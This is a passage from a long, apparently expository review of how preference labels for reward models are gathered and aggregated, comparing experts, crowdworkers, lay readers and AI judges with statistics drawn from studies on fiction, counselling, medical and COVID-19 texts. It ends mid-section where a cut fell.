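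The method can't tell from the labels alone which raters are right, because reversing all the rewards and all the trust values fits the labels equally well. It therefore relies on reliable raters outnumbering hostile ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, it chose the correct direction about 99% of the time. If two schools of psychiatrists consistently made opposite choices, the method would treat the smaller school as hostile and count its labels as evidence for the replies that school rejected.

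### Strength and spread

Some remedies keep every rater's choice and add information about how strong the preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks comparisons only within a group, such as one rater's labels. If a physician chose A over B in 5 seconds and C over D in 40, the model is trained to give A and B a larger reward gap than C and D.

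In tests with simulated choices and response times, this method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Real response times will be messier. A physician may take 40 seconds because the answers are long, or 5 because she is tired. Grouping comparisons by length would help with the first problem.

Agreement between raters can also be used to measure how strong a preference is. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model simulate ten raters for each pair of responses and required a larger reward gap when more of them agreed. A unanimous vote sets the extra margin to 1, a 7–3 split to 0.4 and a tie to 0. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated public preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, it barely changed. The estimates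 of public preferences were three annotators' guesses about how ten people would choose, and neither these guesses nor the simulated votes can replace real expert votes.

Another approach uses features of each pair, such as length, to estimate how likely its label is to have been flipped. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), standard methods lost accuracy sharply as researchers flipped more labels, while a method that modelled the flips lost much less. The researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them themselves. With real experts, a pattern linked to length could be a bias or a sincere preference for brevity.

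All these methods still give each response a single reward, which hides disagreement just as an average score does. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a distribution for each response, with a mean for its overall appeal and a variance for how much opinions of it differ.

On MultiPref, this mean-and-variance model predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at identifying contested pairs. Given one contested and one agreed pair, it would rank the contested one as more divisive 61.5% of the time, against 45.8% for the Bradley-Terry model and 50% by chance. A version that predicted the full spread of ratings scored 64.8% on the same measure with HelpSteer2, though it predicted preferences slightly less accurately. Both versions would still miss many contested pairs.

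A developer also has to decide how to treat the spread in ratings. Suppose one reply has an average rating of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an average of 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Rewarding the average favours the first reply, which is more divisive. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives scores of 2.0 and 2.65, which favours the second. A developer might reasonably choose the second rule for replies about suicide, but it could remove what makes a poem interesting.

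Before down-weighting anyone, the developer can give the apparently unreliable raters the same pairs and see whether they agree with one another. Two careless raters who each choose A 60% of the time would agree on about 52% of pairs, while two raters who share a firm minority view would agree on nearly all of them. If agreement is high, the labels should not be treated as random noise. The raters could still share a misunderstanding, so someone should ask them what they were looking for.

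## Do experts and crowdworkers pick the same winner?

The best public data on how many labels would change if a developer replaced experts with cheaper crowdworkers come from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, and about 26% of all judgments were ties.

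In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265) of the 2,885 comparisons on which the raters within each pool agreed. On another 14.4%, one pool picked a winner and the other called a tie, so the two pools' labels differed on 23.6% in total. These main results leave out comparisons on which raters in either pool disagreed with each other, because two raters who disagree can't form a majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons.

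Jha calls 9.2% a floor because comparisons on which both pools are unanimous tend to be easy. For the whole dataset, Jha gives a range of 2.5% to 29.8%, which mostly reflects how split pools are counted. The 2.5% is the same 265 comparisons divided by all 10,461. The 29.8% comes from counting A as the experts' choice whenever one expert chose A and the other chose B.

Jha found similar rates on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. On 246 comparisons, the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. This result compares two kinds of expert rather than experts with crowdworkers.

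### Why the ranking of models didn't change

Despite these reversals, experts' and crowdworkers' preferences produce the same ranking of MultiPref's six models. A model's rank depends on its win rate, which stays the same if crowdworkers reverse 50 of its wins and 50 of its losses.

The cancelling isn't perfect. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance of them swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time.

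Larger leaderboards are more fragile because the models on them are closer together. Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates and estimated how often a switch of pools would change the order:

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

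These estimates assume that each model's shift is independent of the others, and Jha had only six models to check that with. A change of rank can also be trivial, such as a swap between 14th and 15th place.

Reward models are trained on individual preference pairs rather than win rates, so 50 reversals in one direction and 50 in the other change 100 labels, even though they cancel out in the win rate. Jha concludes that anything trained on individual labels is exposed to the full disagreement between pools, but calls this a conjecture for reward models and didn't train any.

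The conjecture is right about the labels, but the effect on the reward model depends on whether the reversals follow a pattern, which the 9.2% reversal rate doesn't show. Random reversals act like ordinary labelling mistakes, and Wu's experiment suggests that swapping 10% of labels lowers accuracy by about one point. If experts consistently prefer shorter answers to medical questions and crowdworkers prefer longer ones, reward models trained on the two sets of labels will learn different rules, and policies trained with those models will behave differently.

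### How often would two identical pools disagree?

Some reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers wanted exactly the same thing. Suppose every rater in both pools shares one standard and gives the answer it favours with probability a. As before, two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Among comparisons where both pools are unanimous, the share on which they pick opposite winners is:

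2a²(1 − a)² / (a² + (1 − a)²)²

When a is 81.5%, this comes to 0.0455 / 0.488, or about 9%. This calculation, which isn't in Jha's paper, assumes no difference between the pools and still matches the observed 9.2%.

The assumed value of a, 81.5%, is realistic. Two such raters would agree on 70% of the comparisons that neither called a tie. If ties fell at random, the two would give the same label on about 45% of all comparisons, and MultiPref's experts gave the same label on 49.9%. But the result is sensitive to this assumption. If a were 85%, identical pools would reverse only about 6% of winners.

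The formula ignores ties and treats all comparisons as equally hard. Letting difficulty vary raises the expected number of reversals. Suppose raters all agree on 40% of comparisons and flip a coin on the other 60%. Two raters would still agree 70% of the time, but identical pools would pick opposite winners in 13.6% of the comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. Counting ties, by contrast, lowers the observed reversal rate. Excluding comparisons that just one pool called a tie raises it from 9.2% to at least 10.7%.

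The comparison can be made with real raters for MT-Bench. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected MT-Bench votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and measured how often two of them agreed.

| | Two people picked at random | Authors and recruited experts |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 33–37% | 30.5% |
| Opposite winners | About 12% | 8.5% |

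The 12% follows because they agreed on 81–82% of the comparisons where neither person called a tie, and these were about two-thirds of the total. Jha's two pools disagreed with each other slightly less often than two individuals did. Pools of several people who all agree should disagree with each other less often than individuals do, but most of these pools were probably one person. Neither pool was split on 246 of the 292 comparisons that both had rated, far more than we would expect if each pool had two or more people who agree about two-thirds of the time. The MT-Bench reversals are therefore no evidence that the authors and the recruited experts had different standards.

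MultiPref's win rates give better evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so by a rough calculation, random disagreement would shift its win rate by about 1 point between the two pools. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, probably too much for chance alone. But the pools may differ mainly in how often their raters call ties or disagree with each other, since Jha's rule for settling split votes turns such differences into wins and losses.

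Jha also argues that the disagreement isn't concentrated on hard cases, because the pools' labels differed about equally often (48.1% to 51.4%) whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. This is surprising because Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between models widened. Jha's rates include all the comparisons on which a tie-breaking rule chose a pool's label, which may have hidden a similar trend. The gap in model quality is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because a strong model and a weak one can give equally good answers to an easy question.

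### Comparing disagreement within and between pools

The reversal rate has to be compared with how much each pool disagrees internally. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, provide a general way to do this. Their cross-kappa has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, except that every pair of ratings contains one from each pool:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools / expected disagreement between pools)

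A low cross-kappa can mean that the pools have different standards or just that everyone's ratings are noisy. To separate these, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within the pools:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within pool 1 × kappa within pool 2)

A value near 1 means that people from different pools agree about as well as people from the same pool do. Wong and colleagues tested the measure on four million judgments of facial expressions, made by raters in three cities who watched the same videos and followed the same instructions.

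| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters hardly agreed on awe, whether they were in the same city or different ones. On contentment, they agreed reasonably well within each city but not at all between cities, so raters in each city seem to have shared their own idea of what contentment looks like. A developer who measured agreement in only one city would have missed this difference.

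MultiPref's published figures aren't detailed enough for the same analysis. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268, but they calculated it across all four raters, so it mixes agreement within each group with agreement between experts and crowdworkers. Jha reports that the experts had a raw agreement of 49.9%, which corresponds to an unweighted kappa of roughly 0.2 given how often raters chose each label. On the comparisons where the experts agreed, the crowdworkers agreed with each other 55% of the time. Neither paper gives a cross-kappa. If it were also about 0.2, it would look low, but it would mean that experts agreed with crowdworkers as well as they agreed with one another.

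A simpler test is to count the comparisons on which two of the four raters chose A and two chose B. Four people can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and only one way puts the experts in one pair and the crowdworkers in the other. If being an expert makes no difference, the two experts should therefore oppose the two crowdworkers in a third of these ties. Jha found about 265 ties of this kind, so if expertise makes no difference, there should be about 530 in which each pool had one vote for A and one for B. Far fewer than 530 would be good evidence that the pools have different preferences. The test also works when some comparisons are harder than others, because it only uses votes on the same comparison.

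Experts and crowdworkers can use rating scales differently. SummEval is a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts, who reached 0.71 after a second round of corrections. But on fluency, alpha between the two groups' median ratings was −0.39.

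A negative alpha could just mean that one pool was stricter, and strictness cancels out in preference pairs. The crowdworkers' ratings on the four criteria were also highly correlated, which suggests a halo effect, while the experts distinguished the criteria more clearly. That difference wouldn't cancel out, so a developer who wants separate scores for accuracy and clarity may need experts even if both pools would usually pick the same winner.

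### Which pool do AI judges resemble?

Many developers now use language models to label some or all of their preference pairs. Jha tested three models as judges on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, and all three matched the crowdworkers' labels more often than the experts'.

| Judge | Matched experts | Matched crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
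| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These figures cover only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha's planned main analysis included all comparisons, and there the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, with two of the three no longer clearly above zero. An earlier, smaller run with the second judge was also inconclusive.

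The direction is consistent, but the cause is unknown. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, which often comes from crowdworkers. The judges might also call ties about as often as crowdworkers do. Answer order and output format affected the judges far more than the choice of pool did. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons, and one judge gave the same verdict only 47.2% of the time when Jha changed just the output format.

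A judge that leans towards the crowd might still be a better substitute for experts than the crowd is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowdworkers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. The average alpha with the human coders was 0.329 for the language models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers, and the language models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Labelling texts is a different task from choosing between chatbot answers, but the same comparison could be made with MultiPref by measuring how often the crowdworkers matched the experts.

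### Sending some comparisons to people and the rest to AI

Lester James Miranda and colleagues built the MultiPref dataset to work out which comparisons need a human label. Their router, HyPER, uses a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and AI labels. It chooses the mix with the highest predicted performance. People label the comparisons which that mix assigns to them, and a language model labels the rest.

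The router chooses whether a person or a language model labels each comparison, but not which kind of person. The router paper lists as a key assumption that annotators within a group don't vary, and leaves the difference between experts and crowdworkers for future work. The experts' 50.1% disagreement shows that this assumption is false. If the two experts would label a comparison differently, the value of sending it to them depends partly on which one receives it.

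*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers whose preferences the labels represent. Its method looks for comparisons where an AI label is likely to be wrong about a particular person. Suppose the labelling model gives a 90% chance that she prefers A. If three other models also average 90%, the label's expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. If they average 50%, the error is 0.41, so asking her is more worthwhile. The method gives extra weight to people whom the AI labels currently represent badly, and to any group the developer has chosen to prioritise.

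With human labels for 20% of comparisons, this closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true labels. The raters were simulated personas with synthetic preferences, so real people may be harder to predict. A router that maximises average performance might fail to account for a minority of experts, but a developer could use the same weights to protect them.

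People and AI can also label the same comparison together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports how often several methods matched a set of trusted human labels:

| Method | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

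Help from a language model added 6 points on objective tasks, where the model can check facts or calculations that people find difficult, but only 1 point on subjective ones. People may also defer to the AI. When Zheng and colleagues showed labellers a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some had presumably noticed a real mistake, but a developer who wants an expert's independent preference would need to record it before the expert sees the AI's judgment.

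## Do readers, patients and clients want what experts want?

The MultiPref comparisons cover general prompts, where specialist training may have little effect on which response a person prefers. Training should matter more in fiction, medicine and counselling. In several studies in these fields, specialists read the same texts as people who resemble their readers, patients or clients. Many of the lay participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so they weren't using a product for their own reasons.

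### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three language models did the same task from the same instructions and 20 sample passages. For each of 30 of these authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's complete works.

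The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts. The writers never judged their own work, and nobody knew who or what had written each excerpt. Both groups chose the excerpt they thought was better written overall or, in a separate task, the one closer in style to a passage by the original author. The writers made about 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

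| Question and AI method | Trained readers: odds ratio for AI | Trained readers who chose AI | General readers: odds ratio for AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. If trained readers choose the prompted AI excerpt 26.5% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.265/0.735, or 0.36. The odds of choosing the human excerpt are the inverse, 2.77. The odds ratio is 0.36/2.77, or 0.13. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 means readers prefer the AI excerpt.

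These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. Every choice for one excerpt is also a choice against the other, so the ratio counts each preference twice and equals the square of the ordinary odds. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, but these readers chose the human excerpt only about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI one. The table's percentages for prompted text were calculated from the odds ratios this way, and the paper's own percentages for fine-tuned text are consistent with the same calculation.

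The two groups had opposite preferences on the quality of prompted text, and neither group's 95% confidence interval included an even split. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and the gap between them shrank from about 31 percentage points to 12. The disagreement therefore depended on the texts being compared as well as on the readers. A developer that had tested only prompted text might have concluded that it had to choose which group to satisfy.

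The evidence that trained readers prefer fine-tuned text is weaker than the evidence that general readers do. The confidence interval for the trained readers' preference runs from about 52% to 63%, and the researchers had only 30 excerpts from the fine-tuned models, each paired with three human ones. The interval accounts for differences between readers but not for the chance that those 30 excerpts were unrepresentative.

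*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. The numbers of writers, authors and pairs are the same, so this is almost certainly the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. The percentages are higher than those in the table because they record the majority vote of three experts on each pair, which exaggerates whichever preference is more common. The lay panel had 131 people, with five judging each pair, and may overlap with the 516.

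The later paper adds the readers' reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that an excerpt was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. Both groups answered the same question about quality but evidently understood "better written" differently.

### When general readers disagree with one another

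Trained readers agreed moderately on the quality of prompted text, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, and general readers' kappa was 0.08. If the researchers coded each choice as "human" or "AI", these kappas mean that two trained readers picked the same excerpt about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%, compared with the 51% that the general readers' shared lean towards AI would have produced by itself.

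Fine-tuning raised kappa to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general readers, even though general readers now chose the AI text 70% of the time. A group can clearly prefer one kind of text on average and still hardly agree on which particular texts are better. A reward model trained on such labels would learn little more than that readers usually prefer AI text.

Kappa also gives a rough idea of how much opinion shifted from one pair to the next. For a choice between two options, the variance between pairs is about:

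kappa × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the overall share of choices that went to the AI excerpt. For general readers judging prompted text, the variance is 0.08 × 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. So on most pairs, between 43% and 71% of general readers would choose the AI excerpt. If those shares follow a bell curve, a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match an individual reader's choice only about 63% of the time, compared with 57% for one that always picked the AI excerpt.

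If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged each prompted pair, close to the 0.68 for three trained readers. A developer can therefore measure what general readers prefer on average, but this takes about six times as many people as with trained readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers because their tastes are diverse. This is plausible, but readers would also have disagreed if they had skimmed the excerpts or found both about equally good. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so it isn't clear whether readers had firm preferences that differed from one another or, on most pairs, hardly any preference.

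### Therapists and users rate the same answers

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* that experts and lay people tended to have the same preferences about counselling answers. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public site where licensed therapists answer questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 users, about 70% of whom had been in therapy, and only 23 licensed therapists. Each person rated the answers to three questions without being told that AI had written any of them.

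Both groups rated the answers on the same five statements: that the answer was clear, answered the question, was encouraging and supportive, was respectful and non-judgmental, and was one they liked overall. Both rated the AI answers higher on every statement, for all three chatbots. The therapists also rated the AI answers as more acceptable from a professional perspective.

The evidence from therapists is much weaker than the evidence from users. All the users' results were far beyond any plausible significance threshold, but only three of the therapists' 18 survived a strict correction for the number of tests. This doesn't show that therapists preferred AI answers less strongly. They rated only 69 pairs of answers, compared with the users' 450, so the same average preference would have produced much weaker statistical evidence.

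The comparison also favoured AI in two ways. The therapists on Counsel Chat were writing short public posts to strangers, which isn't how they would talk to a client. The AI answers were also much longer: a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time. The researchers checked every answer beforehand to make sure that none was harmful. This was sensible, but it removed the faults that a therapist would be most likely to notice and a user most likely to miss.

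High ratings for AI answers didn't mean that people wanted AI help. For a mental health question, 76% of users preferred a human therapist and only 9% preferred a chatbot. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot for general information, but 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. The source also mattered to some of the fiction writers once they learned that they had chosen AI text. In interviews with 21 of them, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that writers began to define good writing by the author's process and intention instead of the quality of the prose. Blind preference labels can't record whether a rater, expert or not, cares where a text came from.

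### Doctors and laypeople rate chatbot replies

The medical studies are harder to interpret because they asked physicians and laypeople different questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 replies from three chatbots, which each answered the same 30 posts from a medical forum. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, and ten laypeople rated how easy the replies were to act on, understand and trust. Both groups were very small, and the laypeople were 25 years old on average.

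| Average rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Actionability (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople ranked the chatbots in the same order as the physicians did on actionability and trust, although the differences in trust are tiny. They reversed the order on ease of understanding. More complete replies probably take more effort to read, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups wanted different things.

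The same pattern appeared within ChatGPT's 30 replies. Laypeople tended to find the replies that physicians rated as more accurate harder to understand, with a correlation of −0.37. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 14%. Claude's and Gemini's replies showed no clear relationship between accuracy and ease of understanding. Laypeople tended to put more trust in Gemini's more accurate replies (a correlation of 0.47).

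Any one of these figures could be due to chance. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations between physicians' and laypeople's ratings, of which about two would pass the usual significance test by chance, and eight passed. In six of the eight, replies that physicians rated higher also did better with laypeople. The two exceptions were the correlations of ChatGPT's accuracy and completeness with ease of understanding.

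The ratings were also noisy. The physicians' average scores had a reliability (ICC) of 0.49 and the laypeople's 0.50. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.16 for physicians and 0.09 for laypeople. Even if the two groups had wanted exactly the same thing, their average ratings would have correlated at only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.5. A correlation near zero in this study is therefore weak evidence that the groups have unrelated standards.

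### Patients and rewritten answers

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers with AI answers and with AI rewrites of the physicians' answers, which had to be easier to understand without changing the meaning. Medical experts rated accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone, all on a scale of 1 to 5.

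The paper concludes that no AI version surpassed the physicians in the experts' ratings, but the physicians' answers scored a perfect 5 on every expert measure, so AI could at best have tied.

Patients' ratings depended heavily on where the original answer came from. In one set, the "physician" answers were explanations from American government health websites, and patients gave them 2.5 for trust. Rewrites raised this to between 4.5 and 4.7. In the other set, doctors had replied to individual patients on a consultation site, and their answers scored 4.60. Rewriting these added at most 0.35. Most of the apparent gap between experts and patients in the first set may therefore come from the difference between writing for the public and writing to one person.

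The consultation answers produced the sharpest conflict:

| Version | Accuracy (experts) | Trust (patients) | Comprehensibility (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's own answer | 5.0 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| GPT-5 rewrite | 3.0 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| Claude rewrite | 3.0 | 4.90 | 4.95 |
| Claude answer in simple language | 1.5 | 4.75 | 4.85 |

Patients trusted Claude's simple answers slightly more than the physicians' answers, although experts thought Claude's were mostly inaccurate. If this result holds up, it is the strongest reason in any of these studies to prefer expert labels, because a reward model trained on the patients' trust ratings would favour the inaccurate answers.

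However, the expert figures are too unreliable to settle the matter. Their standard deviations suggest that each is based on just two scores. For both rewrites in the table, the standard deviation for accuracy is 2.83, exactly what scores of 1 and 5 would give, so one expert apparently gave the rewrites the highest possible score and the other the lowest. Another standard deviation is impossibly large for a five-point scale. The paper also describes the expert assessment as "simulated" in one place and as the work of a human panel in others.

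### Readers and COVID-19 explanations

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) found that readers preferred AI articles to those by professional fact-checkers, although the AI articles scored worse on measures of good health communication. The articles explained why claims about COVID-19 were false. Each pair had one article by fact-checkers and one by GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral. The 99 readers made 495 comparisons, and favoured the AI article in about 62% of them on clarity, completeness and persuasiveness alike.

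Software, not experts, scored these articles for features such as evidence, certainty and appeals to fairness, which communication theory associates with effective messages. The AI articles scored lower on most features, but the method probably exaggerated the difference. For many features, the researchers used the highest score of any paragraph in the article. Human articles averaged 765 words and AI articles 335, so the human ones usually had more paragraphs and more chances to score highly. Readers, however, saw only pairs of similar length.

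The scores also barely predicted readers' choices. An AI article with more evidence or certainty than its rival was about as likely to be judged persuasive as one with less. For the most part, readers were responding to other qualities rather than rejecting what the software measured. In their comments, they praised AI articles for being direct and calm and for citing reputable organisations.

Readability formulas illustrate why software shouldn't stand in for experts. By these formulas, the AI articles about COVID-19 were harder to read than the fact-checkers', yet most readers found them clearer. The AI counselling answers also scored as harder to read than the therapists', but both therapists and users in that study found the AI answers clearer. An expert panel might also have found the AI articles about COVID-19 clearer.

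Zhou and colleagues didn't assess whether the articles were accurate. They note that AI articles sometimes cited sources incorrectly or cited ones that didn't exist, and that the citations still helped make the articles seem professional. A fact-checker who looked up the references might well have reached the opposite verdict from the readers.

### Agreement, degree and reversal

| Comparison | Experts | Lay raters | Same question? | Result |
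|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling answers | 23 therapists | 150 users | Yes | Both rated AI higher |
| Fine-tuned fiction | 28 trained readers | 516 general readers | Yes | Both preferred AI, general readers by more |
| Style of prompted fiction | 28 trained readers | 516 general readers | Yes | Trained readers preferred human text, general readers had no preference |
| Quality of prompted fiction | 28 trained readers | 516 general readers | Yes | Reversal |
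| Chatbot medical replies | 5 physicians | 10 laypeople | No | Same order of chatbots on trust and actionability, opposite order on ease |
| Rewritten consultation answers | Probably 2 scores per figure | Patients | No | Experts rated rewrites lower, patients rated them higher |
| COVID-19 explanations | None | 99 readers | No | Readers preferred AI, experts unknown |

The quality of prompted fiction is the only case where experts and lay people answered the same question about the same texts and reached opposite preferences. The study that found this is also the largest, so the reversal is probably real. But it may be a poor guide to medicine or counselling, because professionals in literary fiction deliberately train themselves to avoid popular habits of writing.

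### Faults, taste or different questions

The medical reversals could disappear if patients and physicians answered the same question. Suppose one of each reads a correct but dense explanation of why warfarin and ibuprofen don't mix. The physician gives it 5 for accuracy, and the patient gives it 2 for ease of understanding. Their scores seem to conflict, but both might choose this answer over a friendlier one that was wrong, and both might like a clearer version of the correct answer best. Neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Barone and colleagues can rule this out, because neither asked the two groups to rate the same quality.

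Experts may also notice faults that other people miss, which is the most likely explanation when their ratings differ on accuracy. Patients presumably want accurate advice, so an expert's label for accuracy is a better guide to what they want than their own ratings are.

The fiction study's question about style gives some support to the same explanation, because readers could compare the excerpts with a passage by the original author. When the AI text came from prompting, trained readers agreed fairly well on which excerpt was closer in style (kappa 0.58) and usually chose the human one. General readers split evenly and hardly agreed (0.10), as they would if they couldn't see the difference. After fine-tuning, general readers chose the AI excerpt 80% of the time and their kappa rose to 0.26, so they could apparently judge style when the difference was large enough. But the study has no measure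 of closeness to the author apart from the readers' judgments, and writers from similar programmes may share an idea of what counts as style.

General readers preferred the prompted AI excerpts on quality, and missed faults can't fully explain this. If these readers had merely overlooked the flaws in the AI text, they should have split evenly between the excerpts. They must have liked something about the AI text, and their comments suggest it was how easily it flowed. Trained readers may have noticed the flow too but cared less about it, which would be a difference of taste.

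Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to find out what trained readers disliked by using software that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. Trained readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with higher scores. But the software flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score showed little more than whether AI or a human wrote the excerpt. The effect on style, a factor of 6.3, is the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.16. The analysis therefore restates the trained readers' preference without explaining it.

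Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, and all three measured features together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of the link. Most of what trained readers objected to remains unidentified.

With clichés, too, it is hard to separate a fault from a matter of taste. A phrase becomes tiresome only to someone who has seen it many times. A writer who has read hundreds of workshop stories may wince at "a breath she didn't know she was holding", while a general reader finds it vivid. The writer is right that the phrase is common, but that doesn't mean the text is worse for the general reader.

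Loyalty to colleagues can't fully explain experts' preferences. The trained readers strongly preferred their fellow writers' work to text from prompted AI, but they preferred text from fine-tuned AI to the same writers' work. Therapists also rated AI answers above those of other therapists. In both cases the experts didn't know the source, and they seem to have judged the text itself.

A follow-up experiment could separate missed faults from differences in taste more directly. Experts and lay readers would first choose between the same two texts. The researchers would then show the lay readers the fault that experts had named, such as an invented citation, a wrong dose or a cliché, and ask them to choose again. If lay readers switched, the developer would learn that expert labels predict what those readers would want if they knew more, whereas readers who kept their choice would not share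 the experts' standard.

Such an experiment would need a control, because people may defer to any confident criticism, as some MT-Bench labellers perhaps did with GPT-4's judgments. Some lay readers should therefore see an equally confident but trivial criticism. If readers shown the real fault switched their preference more often than this group, only the difference would count as evidence that they had missed something they cared about.

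## Can a reward model fitted to one group serve another?

Random disagreements between experts and users affect a reward model less than a consistent difference in taste does. Training a reward model on one group's labels and testing it on another's shows how much such a difference matters.

### Two researchers' taste in ideas

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, ran a small test of this kind. They took 400 real research requests and had five language models propose ideas for each. Two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated all 2,000 ideas. They then trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings.

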